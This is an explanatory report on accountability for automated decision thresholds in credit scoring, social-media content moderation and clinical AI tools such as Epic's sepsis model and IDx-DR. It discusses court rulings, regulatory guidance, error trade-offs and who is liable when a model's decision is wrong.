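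Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others, including two firms that test lending models for discrimination, sued in Washington in May. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case and that written arguments will run until 12 January 2027. It predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court, where the CFPB may win because ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed the second suit on 29 October.

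Other federal agencies have taken the same position as the CFPB. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). States can still apply their own laws, and New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association is asking a federal court to strike it down, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

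The lenders' argument has some force if the only way to close a gap is to set different cut-offs for different races. Often, though, a lender can switch to a model that predicts default about as well with a smaller gap, and apply it identically to everyone. Dropping the college variable would be one such change.

Bank regulators also rewrote their guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty model. Since 2011 they had expected banks to validate their models, including ones they bought. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced that framework and is meant mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. It still covers validating vendors' products, according to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). It excludes generative and agentic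 AI but includes other AI models (Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*), so it still applies to ordinary credit scores.

FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* notes that the new text sets no enforceable standards. The agencies also rescinded a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). A small bank that buys a score is now under less official pressure to check whether the score works for its own customers.

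### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

EU law applies more directly to the developer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must have safeguards, including the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

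A lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, rather than SCHUFA itself, made the actual decisions.

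The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the result. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. On those facts, the score effectively determined the outcome before anyone at the bank looked at the application.

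The court also argued that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its scoring, and the bank would have that duty but generally lack the information to fulfil it. American law formally allows this gap and leaves the lender to close it by getting the reasons from its vendor.

The judgment moves accountability towards the developer. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, reads it as placing the Article 22 duties on the credit agency "rather than just on the lender". The agency needs one of the three exceptions to score people at all in these circumstances. This requirement still applies when a loan officer signs each refusal but almost never departs from the score.

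How far the ruling moves accountability depends on the lenders. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, stresses that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks relied on it. The same score could be a decision at a bank that follows it mechanically but only evidence at one that also considers the applicant's income and savings. A credit agency cannot tell from its own records how a bank uses the score. It could ask its clients to promise that they weigh other factors, but a court would then have to find out whether they did.

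The bank also still sets the cut-off, so while SCHUFA can explain how it arrived at OQ's score, only the bank can explain why that score was too low. The court left it to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German provision that might authorise the scoring, because that provision regulates how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them.

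### What does an explanation have to contain?

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. The agency then sent her information showing that her credit standing was very good. It said only that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

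The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the court's February 2025 ruling that CK was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision. The full judgment, available on BAILII, requires the agency to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that she can see which of her personal data it used and how. The agency must do this even if the calculation is complex, and if it produced one profile for the phone company and a different one for her, it must explain the difference.

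An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the agency to hand over its mathematical formula. The CJEU said that neither a bare formula nor a full description of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand either. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. CK would learn much more from that than from "length of residence".

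If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs secrecy against the applicant's rights. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this. Claiming a trade secret, as SCHUFA did in its reply to OQ, would no longer be enough to refuse such a request.

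The suggested explanation is hard to give because it requires information from both the agency and the phone company. To tell CK, for example, that she would have got the contract with two fewer late payments, someone has to know how late payments affect the score, which the agency knows, and what score the contract required, which the company knows. Unless they share this information, the agency can tell her only how her score would have changed.

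American law covers more decisions. Its duty to give reasons applies however the lender decided, while the European right to an explanation of the logic applies only to solely automated decisions. An applicant whose bank actually weighs the score against other evidence may therefore not have that right. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, partly closes this gap. It lets consumers ask the lender for human intervention and an explanation when a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a person made the final decision.

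### Should the lender answer for a score it cannot inspect?

The argument for holding the lender responsible is that it chose the score, set the cut-off and knows its customers. It can see that a nurse's income fell because of parental leave, when the score reflects only two late payments. It can also press the developer to change its product. American score developers routinely supply "reason codes" with each score because lenders need them for refusal letters. A duty on lenders has therefore changed what developers build, without regulators having to instruct the developers.

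The lender may be signing a statement it cannot check. A large bank can demand documentation and test results before it buys, but a small credit union has to take the standard product. Dominic Piernot and Ana Jankov, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), argue that the organisation which must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Business systems often record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version or the thresholds that shaped the result. If the vendor has since updated the model, there may be no way to reconstruct the refusal.

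A lender can still test a model without seeing inside it. It can compare predicted with actual defaults among its own borrowers, and it can change one input at a time to see whether the score moves as the reason codes imply. The lender cannot use these tests to find out whether the developer's data about an applicant was wrong, or whether the model contains a variable like Earnest's.

It therefore makes sense to hold each company responsible for what it controls. The developer should answer for the data, the score and the accuracy of the reason codes, and the lender for the cut-off and the refusal. Applicants should be able to start with the lender, because they dealt with it directly, and the law should require the developer to give the lender whatever it needs to answer them truthfully. SCHUFA and the new directive together bring Europe fairly close to this arrangement, while the United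 States relies on lenders to obtain the same help by contract.

Better explanations would let people correct errors and work on the right problem before they apply again, but they would not change the cut-off. The lender in the example would still save $200,000 by refusing all 1,000 people in the 600–639 band, even if it sent each of them a perfect explanation.

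## Content moderation: what happens when the platform sets its own error rate?

A large social media platform often builds its own classifier, sets the cut-offs, writes the rules that the classifier enforces, and measures its own error rate. A lender, by contrast, usually buys its credit score from another company and applies it under rules that lawmakers wrote. The users here are the people who post and read. They are also affected persons, as is anyone whom a post attacks, even without an account. The operators are the human moderators who review what the software doesn't settle.

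### From a score to a removal

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes how the company's software estimates how likely a post, comment or photo is to break a particular rule. Depending on the result, the software does nothing, shows the item to fewer people, removes it, or sends it to a moderator. Moderators see the most severe, fastest-spreading and most probable violations first. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million items in the EU, excluding adverts and Marketplace listings, and software made 81% of those removals.

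Meta doesn't publish its cut-offs, but a few became public in October 2023, after Hamas's attack on Israel. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta normally hid comments once its software was 80% certain they were hostile, and had lowered the threshold to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories.

An invented example shows what such a change does. Out of a million new posts, 1,000 break a platform's rule on harassment.

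| Removal cut-off | Rule-breaking posts removed | Innocent posts removed | Rule-breaking posts left up | Share of removals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 15 | 700 | 95% |
| 0.90 | 500 | 75 | 500 | 87% |
| 0.70 | 800 | 800 | 200 | 50% |

Raising the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.95 prevents 60 mistaken removals but leaves up 200 more posts that break the rule. Mistaken removals fall by 80%, although the software itself is unchanged. Under the cost-based formula, the change is worth making only if a wrongful removal does more than three times as much harm as a missed post. The platform could instead keep the cut-off at 0.90 and send posts scoring between 0.70 and 0.90 to moderators, who would read 1,025 posts and find 300 violations.

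Real classifiers face a harder version of this trade-off. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) tested several classifiers on 540,000 tweets, all posted on a single day in September 2022 and labeled by native speakers. No cut-off caught most of the hate speech without also flagging much harmless material, often tweets that were merely rude. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. But only about 0.3% of all tweets were hateful, so deleting that top group would remove roughly 20 other tweets for each hateful one. Newer models may do better, but even the human annotators agreed only moderately on what counted as hate.

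The scores are still accurate enough to help moderators choose which tweets to review. In a simulation with the number of moderators Twitter had reported, reviewing the top-scoring tweets prevented about a quarter of engagement with hate speech. Preventing 80% of engagement with English-language hate speech would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the hate speech that stays online reflects platforms' spending more than the technology's limits.

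### Meta's January 2025 change

In January 2025 Meta announced that it had been removing too much content. It had taken down millions of items a day the month before, and it estimated that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Its software would now focus on illegal and severe violations, and the company would rely more on people reporting posts for lesser ones. It switched off systems that made too many mistakes, raised the removal thresholds of others, and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. It also loosened some of its rules, including those on hateful conduct.

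Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States halved within one quarter, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the total reduction at more than 75%. Some of the reduction probably came from removing less, since a company that removes half as much with the same accuracy makes half as many mistakes. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) reports that automatic removals of harmful content fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after it.

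Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a better measure of accuracy than the number of mistakes, which can fall just because the platform removes less. The estimate for December 2024 implied precision of 80–90%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, just over 90% for Facebook and 87% for Instagram. By mid-2026 they were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta seems to have become more accurate, but the improvement looks smaller than a 75% drop in mistakes in the United States suggests.

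To track the harm it misses, Meta estimates "prevalence", the share of all views that go to content breaking its rules. For bullying and harassment on Facebook, this rose slightly in the first quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content, which mostly means gory images, rose much more. (Meta counts threats separately.)

| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's main explanation |
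|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Changes in how reviewers label the samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | "Real world events" |

The share has roughly tripled, but the new labelling in the third quarter of 2025 makes the earlier and later figures hard to compare, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise is real.

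A better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake at once. Meta says that large language models helped it cut the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, while precision did not fall.

### What the company's own figures leave out

Reviewers working for Meta estimate precision by checking a sample of removed posts against the company's policies (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). The result shows how consistently Meta applies its own rules. If Meta drops a rule, posts that broke it no longer count in the prevalence figures, even though people still see them. For this reason, SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, argued that the stable figures of early 2025 probably did not reflect what was happening on the platforms.

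According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the harassment figure also includes only cases that a reviewer can recognise without deeper context, so it leaves out a cruel nickname that only the victim and her classmates understand. In March 2026, Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. If that AI has the same blind spots as the AI that removes posts, the prevalence figure will omit the harmful posts that the removal system missed.

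Outside groups have tried to measure the effects. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, analysed nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives in the six months before and the six months after the change. Abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000 and violent threats from 1,800 to 7,600, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026).

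But the total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, as Meta had begun recommending more political content. Threats per comment therefore rose by about two thirds, and abuse per comment by just over a quarter. The politicians still received four times as many threats in total. CCDH used AI to label the comments, with an accuracy of about 79%. The second period also began as Donald Trump returned to office, which may explain some of the anger.

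The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, found a similar pattern. According to JNS, the League counted 6.5 antisemitic comments a day directed at 30 Jewish members of Congress before early February 2025 and 29.9 a day afterwards.

Meta questioned CCDH's conclusions and said that its own data showed a stable prevalence of hate speech throughout 2025. Both could be right, because comments to members of Congress are a tiny part of Facebook, and a platform-wide average can hide a large increase for a few people.

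### What moderators answer for

Meta says around 40,000 people work on safety and security, and it hires outside companies to do some of the reviewing. It regularly audits random samples of moderators' decisions and measures them against its "expectations for policy enforcement". In 2019 the journalist Casey Newton described these audits at a contractor's office in Phoenix in The Verge. Moderators there had a target of 95% accuracy, as judged by auditors, and could lose their jobs over a few errors a week.

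Moderators answer to the company for applying a rule the way an auditor would. They don't have to explain themselves to the person whose post they delete, and that person never learns their name. Nobody penalises them for leaving up a vicious post that the rules allow, and a moderator who thinks a rule is wrong has good reason to apply it anyway. Their decisions also become training data, so the classifiers learn the company's reading of its rules.

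Meta intends to rely less on moderators. By early 2025 it had already begun using language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rule. That confidence level is another operating cut-off, and moderators don't see the posts that clear it. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that AI found more than twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If this holds for other rules, many users would be better off, but the system would have fewer people to notice when a rule produces absurd results.

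### American law protects both kinds of mistake

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, American courts may not treat a platform as the publisher of what its users post. The section also protects platforms that remove, in good faith, material they consider objectionable. So people generally can't sue Facebook for leaving up a threat against a politician or deleting a photographer's picture. Exceptions include federal crimes and copyright. Since May 2026, platforms have also had 48 hours from a valid request to take down intimate images posted without consent.

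A platform that moves a cut-off may lose users, advertisers or political goodwill, but it rarely risks a lawsuit over a particular post. This discourages excessive removal, because platforms that had to pay for every harmful post they missed, and nothing for the innocent ones they removed, would set their cut-offs very low and delete anything doubtful. But neither the target of a threat nor someone whose post was wrongly deleted can make the platform compensate them.

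### What the EU makes platforms disclose

The EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms choose their own cut-offs, but a platform must give reasons when it restricts a post, handle complaints without leaving the decision to software alone, and publish indicators of how accurate its automated moderation is. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

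The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside bodies, reviews decisions by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms, and gives its results in its *Transparency Report* (2026).

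| Who reviewed the decision | Decisions challenged | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, first half of 2025 | Post removed | 2.25 million | 35% |
| Facebook, first half of 2025 | Reported post left up | 1.94 million | 10% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | Post removed | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | Reported post left up | over 2,100 | 63% |

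These are not error rates, because people challenge only some decisions and only the most determined go to an outside body. Even so, Facebook seldom reversed its decision when someone complained about a post it had left up (second row), while outside reviewers disagreed with the platforms in most such cases that reached them (fourth row), even though they apply the platforms' own rules. Because they apply those rules, they can find that a platform misapplied one, but not that the rule or the cut-off is a bad one.

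A platform could use its appeal figures to find badly placed cut-offs. When people appealed, Facebook restored 55% of the posts it had removed for nudity, but only 12% of those it had removed for hateful conduct. Its nudity software may remove too many posts, or people who post hateful comments may appeal more often without good grounds.

Meta's published indicator of accuracy is the share of automated actions that it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For ordinary Facebook posts, the figure ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, and was 10.7% in English. The total is lower than the figure for any single language, probably because it also includes other things, such as adverts or fake accounts. It therefore makes the software look more reliable than it is for posts in Italian, where Meta reversed 23.1%. The indicator also omits wrongful removals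 that Meta never reversed, for example because nobody appealed and the company didn't find the mistake itself.

Outside review works only if the platform cooperates. When a platform doesn't send the disputed post, Appeals Centre Europe rules in the user's favor by default, as it did in 7,378 of about 10,300 decisions. The centre's rulings aren't binding, and it often doesn't learn whether the platform followed them. It received over 5,000 eligible complaints about suspended accounts but could review fewer than 150.

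The published data also has faults. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports that followed the EU's standard template, which cover the second half of 2025. It reports problems at all eight of the largest social media platforms. X, for example, typically filed its reasons for a decision a month late.

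In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram gave users no easy way to flag illegal content, according to The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* (2025). A poor reporting tool would do more harm at Meta because the company increasingly waits for reports before it acts.

### Classifiers that sites get from someone else

Smaller sites often use another company's classifier. For years many chose Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. It gives a text a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1, and Jigsaw suggested that researchers begin with cut-offs between 0.7 and 0.9. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes a trial in which Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, hid posts scoring 0.70 or higher from 50,000 members. Those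 members viewed offensive posts 95% less often than a control group. Perspective also determined which posts counted as offensive, so this result mainly confirms that the filter hid what Nextdoor had set it to hide.

Jigsaw also chose Perspective's target variable, which is whether a comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. A politely worded call to drive a family out of the neighbourhood might score low, although most sites would want to remove it.

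Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to another service. A site that switches can't reuse its old cut-off, because a cut-off of 0.70 will catch different posts on a different classifier.

A site can use OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which returns a score for each kind of harm and a yes-or-no flag. If the site relies on the flag, it accepts OpenAI's cut-off, possibly without knowing what it is. It can instead set its own cut-off on the scores, but OpenAI warns that such cut-offs may need recalibrating when it updates the model. An update could therefore change the site's error rate without anyone at the site deciding to change it.

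In the EU, a site is responsible for a default threshold it took from a vendor, because the DSA's duties apply to the platform regardless of who built the classifier. The smallest companies are exempt from publishing reports. In the United States, Section 230 generally protects the site. The vendor normally answers only to its customers, and those who pay nothing have little influence. A site can protect itself fairly cheaply by having people label a few hundred of its own posts that scored near the suggested threshold, and repeating this after each update.

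### Letting people set their own filter

People disagree about what is offensive, so any single cut-off will be wrong for many of them. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021). LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a given comment toxic. Tuning the toxicity classifier Perspective to individuals improved its accuracy by 86% on average.

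Few people may bother to adjust a filter, however. In an earlier Nextdoor trial in 2022, the site hid comments that a member had reported and that its model scored above a cut-off. Members could bring the comments back with a switch on each thread, but they used it in fewer than 1% of the cases in which it appeared, so Nextdoor's choice of cut-off applied to almost everybody. Some members were probably content with the default, and a control with more settings than on and off might get more use.

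Filters also seem to do little to reduce abuse. Grüning and Katsaros found that in the two Nextdoor trials, each of which followed 100,000 people, hiding offensive content did not significantly change how often people visited or how much offensive content they wrote. They cite an earlier study of Facebook in which people became less likely to post similar comments after the platform removed one of theirs and told them so, but hiding a comment had no such effect.

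A personal filter also can't protect someone from what other people read. Some comments in CCDH's sample gave out politicians' home addresses, and a politician who filtered out those comments could still be in danger from other people who saw them.

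## Clinical tools: who answers for a cut-off the vendor chose?

Several parties usually make decisions about a clinical AI tool before it affects a patient, whereas content moderation can stay within one company. The vendor decides what the tool is for, publishes accuracy figures and proposes a cut-off. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may review the tool as a medical device. The hospital keeps or changes the cut-off, and a doctor decides what to do about each alert. The doctor is both an operator and a user. The patient is also a user, but controls none of these steps.

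### When is software a medical device?

Congress exempted some decision-support software from FDA review in 2016. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance, exempt software must meet four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace
- it works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and single test results
- it gives a health professional recommendations, not directives
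- it lets that professional review the basis of each recommendation independently

Urgent alerts fail the last condition, because the FDA doubts that anyone has time to check the reasoning behind them. The agency names sepsis alarms as an example of a device. It doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it does intend to enforce them if the same software estimates that risk for the next 24 hours.

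The guidance isn't binding, and the FDA loosened it in January 2026. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the FDA will now usually not enforce its device requirements against a tool that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions.

Most AI devices reach the market through a "510(k)" clearance, for which the vendor shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA had authorised 1,614 AI devices by June 2026, according to *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026). *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) summarises a study of 1,357 such devices. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had tested only three on outcomes such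 as death or readmission. Clearance is therefore little evidence that the vendor's cut-off will help a hospital's own patients.

Some widely used tools have no FDA clearance. In May 2026 Bayesian Health announced the first clearance for a continuous AI sepsis monitor. Epic's model, which also scores patients around the clock, had by then been running in hundreds of hospitals for years. Clearance may now bring in money, since Bayesian Health (2026) reported in September that Medicare had approved an add-on payment for its device.

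The FDA is also working out how to judge devices built on generative AI, and in August it asked for comments on a discussion paper (FDA, 2026). The paper's framework takes into account how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a broadly supportive letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The same model could then face a stricter release standard for ordering a drug than for explaining one.

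### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. At a cut-off of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. Alerts on a random 18% of stays would have caught about 18% of the cases. The AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

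Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low cut-off, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that each health system has to set its own. Jercich notes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the researchers' cut-off of 6 was within the range Epic recommended. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than the 67% of cases missed at 6. No cut-off can make up for a model that ranks patients poorly, so Epic was telling hospitals to solve a problem that lay mainly in its model.

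The researchers and Epic both cited the same 183 patients with sepsis, whom the model flagged and doctors had not treated promptly. The researchers considered this a small number, only 7% of all sepsis cases, while Epic saw patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. To find them, staff would have had to respond to 6,971 alerts, or about 37 others for each patient. If a miss is as bad as 49 false alarms, as in the invented example, responding to that many alerts would be worthwhile, provided that staff had the time and the alerts led to earlier treatment.

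Staff did not always have time for the sepsis alerts. The University of Michigan paused them in April 2020, a few weeks after its first Covid-19 patient arrived, because nurses said there were too many (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*). A person quoted by MedCity News (2021) said the alerts also distressed nurses because each one made them wonder whether they were failing the patient.

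Part of the trouble was how Epic defined sepsis, the model's target variable. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which was imprecise and not what matters to patients (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model may also have been picking up doctors' own suspicions, and an alert is of little use to a doctor who has already ordered a blood culture. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* describes a later study in which the model identified high-risk patients correctly 87% of the time when it could use data from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% with only data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, with only data from before a blood culture was ordered.

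The Epic sepsis model's performance varied across nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues found that the model caught too few cases to be useful in two county emergency departments (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024).

Epic says it began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, and gave it to customers in August 2022 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). Wong and colleagues found that the new version performed better than the original at every cut-off in all four health systems they studied, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. But in August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the old version, while 95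 used the new one.

### Adjusting the cut-off to one hospital

Mass General Brigham, a group of nine Boston-area hospitals, tested the new version before deciding whether to use it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the model on about 250,000 of the group's past patient visits, then had it silently score patients during 198,494 more. The results depended on how they defined sepsis.

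| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Share of visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and training this model | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

A hospital has to pick a definition of sepsis before it can pick a cut-off, and it has a financial and reputational reason to prefer the definition Medicare uses to judge it. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the cut-off with the best statistical balance between sensitivity and specificity was 9. It caught 82% of cases, and staff would have had to evaluate about nine patients for each case caught. Epic had suggested starting at 25. Neither number is right in itself, because the statistical balance doesn't account for how many nurses are on duty.

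Many hospitals also mute an alert for some hours after it first appears, which in effect changes the cut-off. When Tuttle and colleagues judged every score separately, they counted 24 false alerts for each true one, which gives hospitals a reason to mute. But when the researchers simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. An early false alarm can silence the system during the hours when the patient becomes septic.

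Some cases would be missed at any cut-off. The new version is unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began during that period, and the validation study excluded them.

A silent trial like the one in Boston takes data analysts and several months. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local patients. The law may discourage the others from changing the default cut-off, because after a death, a hospital that had changed it would have to justify its choice, while one that had kept it could say the vendor chose it.

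### An eye test whose developer accepts liability

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now LumineticsCore, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. A staff member in an ordinary doctor's office photographs the patient's retinas. The software refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. No doctor interprets the photographs, and the clinic can't change the cut-off.

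Before the main trial, the developer set its release standard at a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5%. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and could analyse 819 of them. The software referred 173 of the 198 people who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. Corrected for the recruitment of extra high-risk patients, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%.

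Both figures exceeded the goals, though with so few diseased patients the true sensitivity could have been as low as 82%. Abràmoff founded the company, but an independent reading centre determined who had the disease.

The company says it accepts liability for the test's mistakes when clinics use it as intended, and it carries malpractice insurance to cover them, so the party that set the cut-off pays for the misses. That is probably why customers can't adjust the cut-off, since few companies would accept liability for one that somebody else could change.

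The test can help patients who would otherwise go without an eye exam. In a randomised trial by Wolf and colleagues (2024), every young person with diabetes who was offered the AI test at their clinic completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist. Yet adoption has been slow. Wu and colleagues (2024) found about 15,000 claims for AI eye tests of this kind by mid-2023 in a large database of American insurance claims, in a country where more than 35 million people have diabetes.

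The liability arrangement has spread even less. It suits retinopathy screening unusually well, because the test checks for one disease, which usually develops slowly enough for the next year's test to catch a missed case. Sepsis can kill within hours, and the outcome depends on whether a nurse sees the alert, whether the doctor agrees and how soon the antibiotics arrive. A sepsis vendor that accepted liability would therefore pay for some of the hospital's mistakes too.

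Vendors can also take the easier option of keeping a doctor in charge. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 American developers, clinicians and researchers about AI agents in healthcare. Interviewees described products that companies market as autonomous but that work under almost total human supervision, partly because of liability. Being in charge makes doctors liable, which in turn keeps them in charge.

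### Who pays for a wrong result?

Malpractice is negligence by a professional, so the court compares the doctor with a competent colleague. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this test to AI advice. A doctor who departs from standard care because the AI recommended it is liable if the patient is harmed, but one who ignores good but unusual advice and provides standard care generally isn't. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes much of the value of a tool that can provide information they lack.

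This could change once AI becomes part of standard care, because ignoring it would then look negligent. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite legal scholars who already see a "double bind", in which doctors get the blame both for following harmful advice and for ignoring helpful advice.

A hospital is liable for its employees' negligence, and in many American states it can also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing or maintaining equipment. A hospital that installed a sepsis model without checking it on any local patients would be vulnerable to such a claim, but the family's lawyer would have to know that the hospital hadn't done this check.

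Holding the vendor liable is harder. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, point out that European law calls a product defective when it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. A vendor could argue that software which misses a tumour performs poorly but isn't unsafe. The EU's new Product Liability Directive leaves this argument open. The paper also cites a count of only 547 product liability cases across 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016.

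The US Supreme Court has held that the FDA's full premarket approval blocks most product liability claims under state law, but a 510(k) clearance generally does not. Most AI devices have only a 510(k) clearance, so patients can usually still sue the vendor. Vendors may respond that they warned the doctor about the tool's limits and that the doctor, as a trained intermediary, was responsible for protecting the patient.

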